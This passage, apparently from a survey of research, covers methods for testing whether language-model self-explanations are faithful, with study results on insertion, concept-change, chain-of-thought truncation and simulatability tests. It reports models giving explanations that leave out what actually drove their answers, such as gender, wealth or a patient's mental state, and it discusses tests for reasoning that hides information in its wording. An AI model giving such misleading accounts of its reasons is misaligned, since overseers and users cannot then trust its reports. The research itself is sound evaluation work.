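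Embedding similarity is an alternative that could link "postcode" with "area", but it would need a threshold. Because words for different things of the same kind have similar embeddings, a threshold loose enough to accept "navy" for "blue" might accept "red" as well. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether an explanation says "because of the postcode" or "regardless of the postcode". In these tests, embeddings are better suited to checking that an edit is small. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the cosine between sentence embeddings to measure how much of the original meaning a rewritten input keeps.

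A language model can classify whether the explanation gives the insertion as a reason. Siegel and colleagues (2025) tried this but kept string matching because early results suggested that the language model would introduce its own errors.

### Correlating influence with mention

A model can always pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Such an explanation mentions every word that mattered but doesn't show the reader which ones they were. Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore require explanations to mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

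They also object to treating influence as all or nothing. An insertion that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% may change the model's choice, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although the second has a much larger effect. They measure the size of the shift by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the insertion. If the probabilities of three labels go from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.6. In one of their examples, the premise describes people riding in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by a distance of 0.7, and the model's explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is poor, but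 the explanation does mention the word that shifted the probabilities.

The test score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the shift and a number that is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four insertions cause shifts of 0.6, 0.4, 0.05 and 0, and the explanations mention only the first two. The average shift is 0.2625 and the average mention is 0.5, so

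r = 0.475 / √(0.246875 × 1) ≈ 0.96

The numerator adds up the products of each pair's distances from the averages, and the denominator contains the sums of the squared distances. If the explanations mentioned the first and third insertions instead, r would fall to 0.25. If they mentioned all four, every mention value would equal the average and the formula would give 0/0, which leaves the correlation undefined, so repeating the input no longer earns a perfect score.

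The researchers tested three sizes of Llama 2, giving each model 20 human-written explanations to imitate. These are the results for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, when it explained after answering:

| Dataset | Changed answers whose explanation omits the word | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the original test but the worst correlation. Its explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. Even the correlation of 0.411 on e-SNLI leaves much of the variation unexplained.

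### Long explanations and large models

In 2025, Siegel and colleagues extended the work to 75 models from 13 families. They simplified the test by recording only whether the answer changed. The resulting correlation, called phi, accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlation, and it can be used for commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable.

One failure shows why a tester can't guess which words will matter. The text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the hypothesis was that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but that would have been just as true of the original text.

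The study also found that the correlation depends on how talkative a model is. Let t be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, f the share of the other insertions that they mention, and k the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then

phi = √k × (t − f) / √((tk + f) × ((1 − t)k + 1 − f))

Random words seldom change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them did so for Qwen2.5-72B. The table applies the formula to two invented styles of explanation:

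| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | phi if half are influential | phi if 1.4% are influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Brief | 40% | 5% | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The thorough style scores higher when half of the insertions matter and lower when few do, even though the explanations are the same. This also happened in practice, where Qwen2.5-72B appeared more faithful when prompted to be concise.

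To fix this, they ask each model for explanations of several lengths and plot t against f. The area under the outer boundary of the points is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. If one model could produce both styles in the table, its area would be 0.79. The area does not depend on how many of the insertions matter.

Larger models within a family scored higher on this measure, and scores rose with task accuracy. This is encouraging, but the tasks were ordinary commonsense questions, where a good model gains little from using a method people would object to. The result may not hold when training discourages the model from giving its real reason for a decision.

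Developers can also train a model to do well on the test. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models when their explanations mentioned an influential insertion or left out an unimportant one. The researchers used equal numbers of influential and unimportant insertions, so a model that always mentioned the insertion would be rewarded only half the time. For Llama 3.1, phi rose from near zero to 0.54 on random words, and to 0.66 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

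The skill was rather narrow. After training on random words, Llama reached only 0.18 on the hints, and training on hints did not help with random words. In a separate experiment, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations. The size of the gains is also somewhat uncertain, because the training labels recorded which insertions influenced the model before training, and its decisions may have changed since. A developer who trains on this test would need a different one to find out whether explanations have become more faithful in general.

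### Changing whole concepts

Real explanations usually cite concepts such as an applicant's age, a patient's symptoms or a person's income, rather than an incidental adjective. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes whole concepts in the input and compares each one's effect on the answer with how often explanations cite it.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and everything else the same, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

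To find such cases systematically, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept removed or changed. They collected 50 responses to each version. A concept's causal effect is the average, over the rewritten versions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities:

D = Σ P′(y) × ln(P′(y) / P(y))

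P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. D is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. For the gender swap, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The second number for each concept is the share of explanations that present it as a reason, again as judged by GPT-4o. For gender, this share is 0. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts.

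Fifty responses give noisy probabilities, and a question may have only three or four concepts to correlate. The researchers therefore fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model, which uses data from all the questions to estimate the effects in each one. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as gender and race, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. A second model of this type estimates the correlations, pulling each question's score towards the average for the dataset.

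They tested three models on 30 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The brackets give 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
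| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain. The results for individual concepts are more informative. One BBQ question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was impossible to determine. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

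When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. It had apparently declined to choose partly because the question mentioned social status, probably as a result of safety training, but its explanations gave ambiguity as the only reason. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out a bias. The model was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was the rich one, but it did not give wealth as a reason. Matton and colleagues note that this may be the more harmful kind of unfaithfulness, even though GPT-3.5 has the higher score.

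In a MedQA question, a young woman has collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses to eat. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect (0.32) on Claude's choice of treatment, but none of Claude's explanations cited it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less. These explanations would mislead a doctor about which facts to double-check.

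The method assumes that GPT-4o can change one concept without changing the others. If two concepts carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect, so both will look unimportant. A correlation is also a poor summary when no concept matters much. On the question about the two men, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answer, so there was almost nothing to correlate. Claude's score of 0.45 (interval −0.18 to 1.00) probably comes mostly from the other questions.

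### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, testers can alter the reasoning while keeping the question the same. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning in four ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each alteration is meant to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

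Truncation tests whether the model's answer was fixed before it finished writing its reasoning. Researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the model to answer immediately. If the answer after one sentence matches the answer after the full reasoning, the later sentences probably did not produce it.

Adding mistakes to the reasoning is another way to test this. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the altered reasoning.

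The table gives the scores for five of the eight sets. Each score is the area above a curve that plots how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning was kept. The score is 0 if the alteration never changes the answer and rises with the number of answers it changes.

| Questions | Truncation | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
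|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and more than 60% of the time on AQuA, so the same model can depend heavily on its reasoning for one kind of question and hardly at all for another. On LogiQA, the reasoning affected the answers without improving them.

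The other two alterations test whether the model uses the text in hidden ways. A longer text gives the model more computation before it answers, which it might use for work the text doesn't describe. The researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of the reasoning. The model might also hide information in its choice of words. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against this.

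Researchers have since varied these tests. Zaman and Srivastava measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, which detects effects too small to change the answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) asks a model to answer using only the explanation, then edits the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

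All of these tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is an accurate account. A model that can solve an easy sum without writing anything may still describe its method correctly, but truncation would count against it because its answer would stay the same. Suppose instead that the bank's model reacts to the postcode by writing a paragraph about debts, then bases its refusal on that paragraph. Deleting the paragraph might change the decision, so the model would pass even though the postcode led to the refusal.

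Some tests add a hint such as "Suggested answer is (A)" and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes reasoning that failed such a test, replaces it with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning contributed to the answer but still omits the main reason the model favored (A).

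Sun points out that deleting a step from the text does not remove the underlying knowledge from the model. Some researchers therefore make the model unlearn the content of a step and check whether its answer changes. But unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

### Comparing which inputs matter

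Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare outputs before and after a change, so at best they show that a model is consistent with itself. A faithful model would be consistent, but a model that produced its answers and explanations by separate internal processes might be too.

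Their own measure, CC-SHAP, needs no edits to the wording. It estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. A token's contribution is its Shapley value, a weighted average, over subsets of the other tokens, of how much adding the token changes the output's probability. Because p tokens have 2ᵖ subsets, the researchers take a random sample. They divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, average over all the words of the explanation, and take the cosine between this list and the list for the answer.

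Suppose the debts, income and postcode in the loan file contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the refusal. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the paraphrase, the cosine between the two sets of contributions is 0.17 / (0.812 × 0.648) ≈ 0.32. If they contribute 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to the postcode explanation, the cosine is about 0.99. Unlike the cosine between text embeddings, this measure gives the faithful explanation the higher score, because it compares the inputs' contributions to the two outputs and needs no reference.

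CC-SHAP assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the same parts of the input as the answer, in similar proportions. This may be too strict, since writing a full sentence can require details that had no part in the decision. It may also be too lenient, because CC-SHAP ignores what the explanation means. If the postcode had led the model both to its answer and to an explanation about debts, the contributions would match and the false explanation would score well. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's workings.

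The researchers ran CC-SHAP alongside seven earlier tests on 11 models. On three of the five tasks, average CC-SHAP scores lay between −0.21 and 0.35, so even the most consistent models were far from 1. Results from the earlier tests varied widely. For the smaller Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0% on truncation and 100% on paraphrasing because its answers stayed the same however the researchers changed its reasoning, and an unchanged answer is a failure in the truncation test but a success in the paraphrasing test.

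The tests also lead to different conclusions about model size. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models are more faithful, Lanham and colleagues found that they are less faithful on most tasks, and Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend. The studies used different models and tasks, but the first two findings could both be true. A larger model may be better at mentioning what influenced it, which raises its score when researchers insert words. It may also be more able to answer without its written reasoning, which lowers its score when they cut that reasoning short.

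## Does the explanation help an observer predict the model?

Inserting a word or changing a concept tests whether an explanation mentions one particular influence. A broader test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in other cases, as it should if it correctly describes how the model decides. This is the idea behind simulatability, and the person or program that makes the predictions is called the simulator.

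### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict the outputs of classifiers and measured how much five explanation methods helped. They found clear benefits in very few cases. For example, the feature-scoring method LIME helped, but only with tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

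The usual measure of this help is called simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it)

The subtraction is needed because many predictions are easy. If a bank's model approves 90% of applications, anyone can predict its decisions with 90% accuracy by always guessing "approved".

In the loan example, suppose a simulator knows the woman's file and that the model refused her. It must now predict the decision on two changed files, one with lower debts (which the model still refuses) and one with a new postcode (which it approves). These are the predictions that a sensible reader might make:

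| Explanation shown | Lower debts | New postcode | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approved | Refused | 0 | |
| Paraphrase | Approved | Refused | 0 | 0 |
| Negation | Refused | Refused | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | Refused | Approved | 1 | 1 |

The postcode explanation correctly comes first, without anyone having to write a reference explanation. But the negation also has a positive gain, even though it is false. A reader who believes the model refused her because her debts were *not* high would expect lower debts to make no difference, which happens to be right. Adding a third file with higher debts would expose the error, because this reader would expect an approval and the model would still refuse. The score therefore depends on which cases the simulator has to predict.

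### When the explanation gives the answer away

In some tests, the simulator must predict the same answer that the explanation is about. The explanation can then give the answer away, a problem that Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In one of their examples, the question is what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and one of the options is "exhaustion". The explanation ends with "you are likely to be exhausted", so a simulator can pick the answer without learning anything about how the model chose it.

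The researchers estimate that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on e-SNLI. They don't consider this a fault, since a good explanation usually makes its conclusion clear. But because of this leakage, a simulator's accuracy is weak evidence about the rest of the explanation.

To correct for this, they trained a T5 model as the simulator and had it predict each answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the answer right from the explanation alone. They then calculate the gain separately for the two groups and average them:

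LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 99%, while the other 100 lower it from 80% to 65%. The plain gain is 0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 15 = 15.6 percentage points, but the adjusted score is only (19 − 15)/2 = 2 points.

Hase and colleagues used it to compare four ways of training T5 to answer and explain. On e-SNLI, the four systems had similar BLEU scores (19.4 to 20.9), but their adjusted scores ranged from −15.8 to 6.7. Human explanations scored 4.3. The simulator still predicted 93.7% of the answers when given the worst system's explanations, so the problem would not have shown up in plain accuracy. They report no correlation between BLEU and the adjusted score, although the same system ranked first on both measures and only the order of the other three differed.

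The corrected score is noisy when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score. The best system's score of 6.7 has a margin of error of 4.5. The non-leaking group also includes explanations that pointed the simulator to a wrong answer, because an explanation counts as non-leaking whenever the simulator guesses wrong from the explanation alone. Some of the negative scores may come from this.

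Three of the researchers checked the method by acting as simulators on 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the T5 simulator's, but the correlation for the gain on individual examples was only 0.29. Crowd workers also rated explanations from 1 to 5, but their ratings did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, so human raters may partly be rewarding explanations for restating the conclusion.

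### Predicting answers to related questions

Leakage is much less of a problem if the simulator has to predict the answer to a different question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the pork belly question.

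To test this systematically, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten related questions for each explanation. Crowd workers then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question. They could use common sense to fill gaps, so "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. If the explanation implied no answer, the researchers dropped the question, which left about 59% of them on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They calculate two scores from the rest:

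- precision = the share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of these questions

Precision measures how often the explanation leads to a correct prediction, and generality measures how widely it applies. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it applies to more kinds of questions.

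Generality measures how varied a set of questions is, and text similarity suits this purpose. Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, the cosine between sentence embeddings, and Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring common words like "is". For example, "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words ("hard", "find" and "Casablanca"). Their similarity is therefore 0.5, and their generality, which is one minus the similarity, is also 0.5.

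The three measures give very different values for the same questions. Average generality on StrategyQA was 0.73 with BLEU, 0.66 with Jaccard similarity and 0.30 with cosine similarity. A generality score therefore means little by itself and can be compared only with scores from the same measure.

The table gives the precision of explanations written before the answer (chain of thought) and after it (post hoc). In the preference task, the model chooses the better of two replies to a post.

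| Model | StrategyQA, before | StrategyQA, after | Preferences, before | Preferences, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise, but writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference to precision. To check the test, the researchers made models argue for the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect explanations that are badly wrong.

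These precision figures overstate how much the explanations help, because they include what a simulator could predict without them. On StrategyQA, the models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, a simulator that knew the right answers could match the model about 76% of the time without using the explanation. Average precision was only 79.8%. Precision exceeded task accuracy by much more on the preference task (89.0% versus 66.7%). But GPT-4 served as the simulator for that task, because people agreed too little with one another, and it may simply tend to make the same choices as the models it was predicting.

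Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was. They compared four explanations of each answer and found almost no rank correlation between plausibility and precision (0.02), although raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.38 with one another. They conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make those explanations a better guide to the model. But precision is noisy for a single explanation. With about six usable questions and a true precision of 80%, the measured precision will typically be off by 16 percentage points. This noise could hide a modest relationship with plausibility but probably not a strong one.

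Generality had no correlation with precision either, so an explanation that covers many cases is not more likely to be right about them. But a wrong prediction doesn't always mean the explanation is flawed. If a model classifies pigs as non-omnivores, its answer that they can't use chopsticks is consistent with its explanation. The simulator predicts the wrong answer because its knowledge differs from the model's, and this lowers the explanation's precision.

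### Summaries and medical advice

Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but an observer can't predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore ask only which pieces of information the output will contain. GPT-4 Turbo splits each explanation into small units, such as "mention the key event" and "include quotes", and writes new inputs to which the explanation should apply. For a new article that contains everything the explanation describes as important, precision is the share of the explanation's units that appear in the model's summary.

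For medical advice, they split the units into facts about the patient and recommended actions. A new patient must match all the facts, and precision is the share of the recommended actions that the model repeats. The table gives the results from human checking, with generality based on cosine similarity.

| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before | 0.52 | 0.81 |
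| News summaries | After | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Someone who relied on GPT-4 Turbo's explanation of its medical advice would be wrong about nearly half of what it would recommend to a similar patient. To check that the scoring hadn't caused this result, the researchers told the model to follow its earlier explanation when writing the new output, and precision rose to 1.00.

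The medical results are less certain than the news results. GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for summaries, and only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained all the necessary facts. The high precision for news may have little to do with the explanations. Nearly any news summary mentions the key event, so a reader would expect it even without an explanation, and the precision score doesn't correct for this.

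### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues do subtract them, and also adjust for how much room there was to improve:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is 0.30. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same NSG, since both remove 30% of the errors. An NSG of 1 means every prediction is right with the explanations, 0 means they don't change accuracy, and a negative value means they lower it. When accuracy without explanations is already high, the denominator is small, so a few predictions can change the NSG a lot.

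The related questions come from real data. The researchers took seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and turned each row into a short description. For every case, they looked for another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. A patient with chest pain might be paired with one who is older and has higher cholesterol. This keeps the changes realistic, whereas questions that a language model invents can combine symptoms that don't occur together or require the simulator to know facts that the explanation doesn't mention.

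This produced 7,000 pairs. Each of 18 models answered the original case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer to the related case, with and without the explanation. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which is an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5%. The average NSG was lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest for diabetes, at 42.8%. For some models on some datasets, the explanations did not help measurably or made predictions worse.

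A simulator might benefit from any sensible account of an answer, even one that didn't come from the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG for the two kinds of explanation was:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
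| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than the replacements in all five families, too consistently to be chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outside observer cannot infer from their answers. But the advantage is small. The replacements provided 88 to 95% of the benefit, so most of an NSG of 30% reflects what any capable model would have said about the case. An explanation can help an observer predict the model simply because the model decides much as a sensible observer would expect.

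The average also doesn't show that 5 to 15% of explanations misled all five simulators. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

However, sex, race and age did not generally cause these failures. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most likely to mislead if the related case differed in education or occupation, which are obviously relevant. The researchers think that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh such factors and are not concealing a bias. Some errors also arise because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a simulator that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer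 to each question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%.

### Unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained a much less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They looked for surprising behavior in models' responses to real user prompts, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

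Simulators read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers tested explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on five simulators of different strengths, and neither model's explanations improved the predictions.

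They then trained both models on tens of thousands of reports from the agent's investigations, to teach them to explain their own behavior by naming its causes and the edits that would reveal those causes. These explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to give specific, confident explanations that were often wrong, and the strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone.

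This study differs from the one by Mayne and colleagues in several ways, and no experiment has separated their effects. The most obvious difference is the kind of behavior studied. A model that estimates the risk of heart disease probably relies on age and chest pain, as most people would expect, so an ordinary explanation has a good chance of being right. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately chose surprising behavior. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to pick two programs from a list of 14, and the reason it gave for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show was a big hit. The model chose the show in all 30 responses when the show was first on the list but in only 4 when it was last. The stated reason is sensible, but it would lead a simulator to expect that the order didn't matter.

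The questions were also harder. The agent had tried the edits that made no difference because it thought they were promising, so they look plausible too. And an explanation of a long conversation may be correct without addressing the edit the simulator has to judge. This is less likely with a description of a patient, which contains only a handful of features.

The models also differed. Mayne and colleagues included leading commercial models among those that explained their own behavior, but acknowledge that stronger simulators were available. A stronger simulator might get more out of an explanation, or might need it less. On present evidence, explanations help observers predict a model when it behaves roughly as expected. Nobody has shown that they help predict surprising behavior, which people would most want explained.

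### Do people benefit as much as language models?

Most of these results come from language models acting as simulators, while the explanations are usually meant for people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models as simulators on questions from StrategyQA. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The simulators could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

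For the 28 people in the study, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The researchers describe this as an improvement, but with 700 predictions in each condition, chance could easily produce a two-point difference. The participants' confidence in their predictions, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some persuasive details also misled people. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

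Language models were also poor substitutes for the participants. On the same questions, the model and the participants made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but the task was narrower because they judged what the explanation implied rather than predicting what the explained model would say.

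The type of question affects the results too. Hong and Roth compared questions that GPT-3.5 had written freely with questions they had changed in set ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact. People gained six points on questions with an added fact and lost two on those GPT-3.5 had written. A researcher could therefore make explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

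If people become more confident without becoming more accurate, fluent writing may be part of the reason. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether fluency makes explanations more informative. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method identified the parts of each passage that most influenced the answer. The researchers either put this evidence into a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had GPT-4o mini rewrite it fluently. GPT-5 mini then predicted the models' answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that matched the answer exactly.

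| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, fixed wording | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential word, fixed wording | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Rewriting made the explanations more readable but much less useful than quoting the sentence. The rewriter had to produce one concise sentence, so it may have dropped details that the simulator needed. A score that measures fluency or resemblance to human writing would not reflect this loss.

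Chains of thought helped most by far, unlike in the two studies with StrategyQA. One reason may be that both questions were about the same passage. In one case, the observer had to predict the model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning had already stated that the passage does not mention that office. When the researchers used Llama 3's chain of thought to predict the other two models, it still raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points when they used it to predict Llama 3 itself. About three quarters of its benefit therefore came from information about the passage that was useful for predicting any of the models.

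### How simulators bypass explanations

A simulator can also predict correctly without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* using ConSim, a test that some of them introduced in 2025. A language model sees examples of a text classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. The classifiers sort texts such as film reviews, news and short biographies into categories. They cannot write, so the explanations are lists of important words, descriptions of concepts inside the classifier, or reasons written by another language model.

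In several of the datasets, simulators given only the task and the category names, without examples or explanations, predicted more than 70% of the classifier's decisions. Half of the test cases were ones that the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct category would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must make the same mistake as the classifier in at least 40% of those cases. It can do this by attempting the task itself and getting the same texts wrong in the same way.

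Simulators scored only slightly higher with explanations than with matching prompts that lacked them. The quality of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In one test, the simulator had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described the concept for dentists with words like "dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "scholarship" and "professor". Simulators averaged 0.712 with both. Telling simulators explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

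Subtracting the accuracy without explanations prevents a method from getting credit for what the simulator already knows, but it doesn't explain why the remaining gain is small. The explanations may contain nothing useful, or the simulator may be ignoring them because solving the task directly is easier. Poché and colleagues consider the second likely because the pattern recurred with three kinds of explanation and three of the four simulators, but they don't claim to have proved it. The clearest gains came on a difficult task with categories such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge helped less.

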